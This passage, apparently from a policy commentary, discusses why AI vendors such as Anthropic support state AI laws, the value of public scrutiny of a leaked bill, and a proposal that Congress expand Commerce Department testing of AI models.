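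Vendors may also back a rule because they think it is right. Anthropic's support for state laws has made it powerful enemies, and Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to Public First's side. The company would also gain from rules that force competitors to publish what it already publishes. Lawmakers don't have to settle which motive is stronger if they can check the proposal itself. Critics checked the leaked bill within days, which they couldn't have done while it was confidential.

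Congress could also pay for its own expertise. In June, Altman asked it to expand the Commerce Department's testing of AI models and to hire more scientists who understand cybersecurity and biological weapons. That would give lawmakers advice from people who don't sell AI, although the department currently works with the laboratories by agreement and depends on their cooperation.
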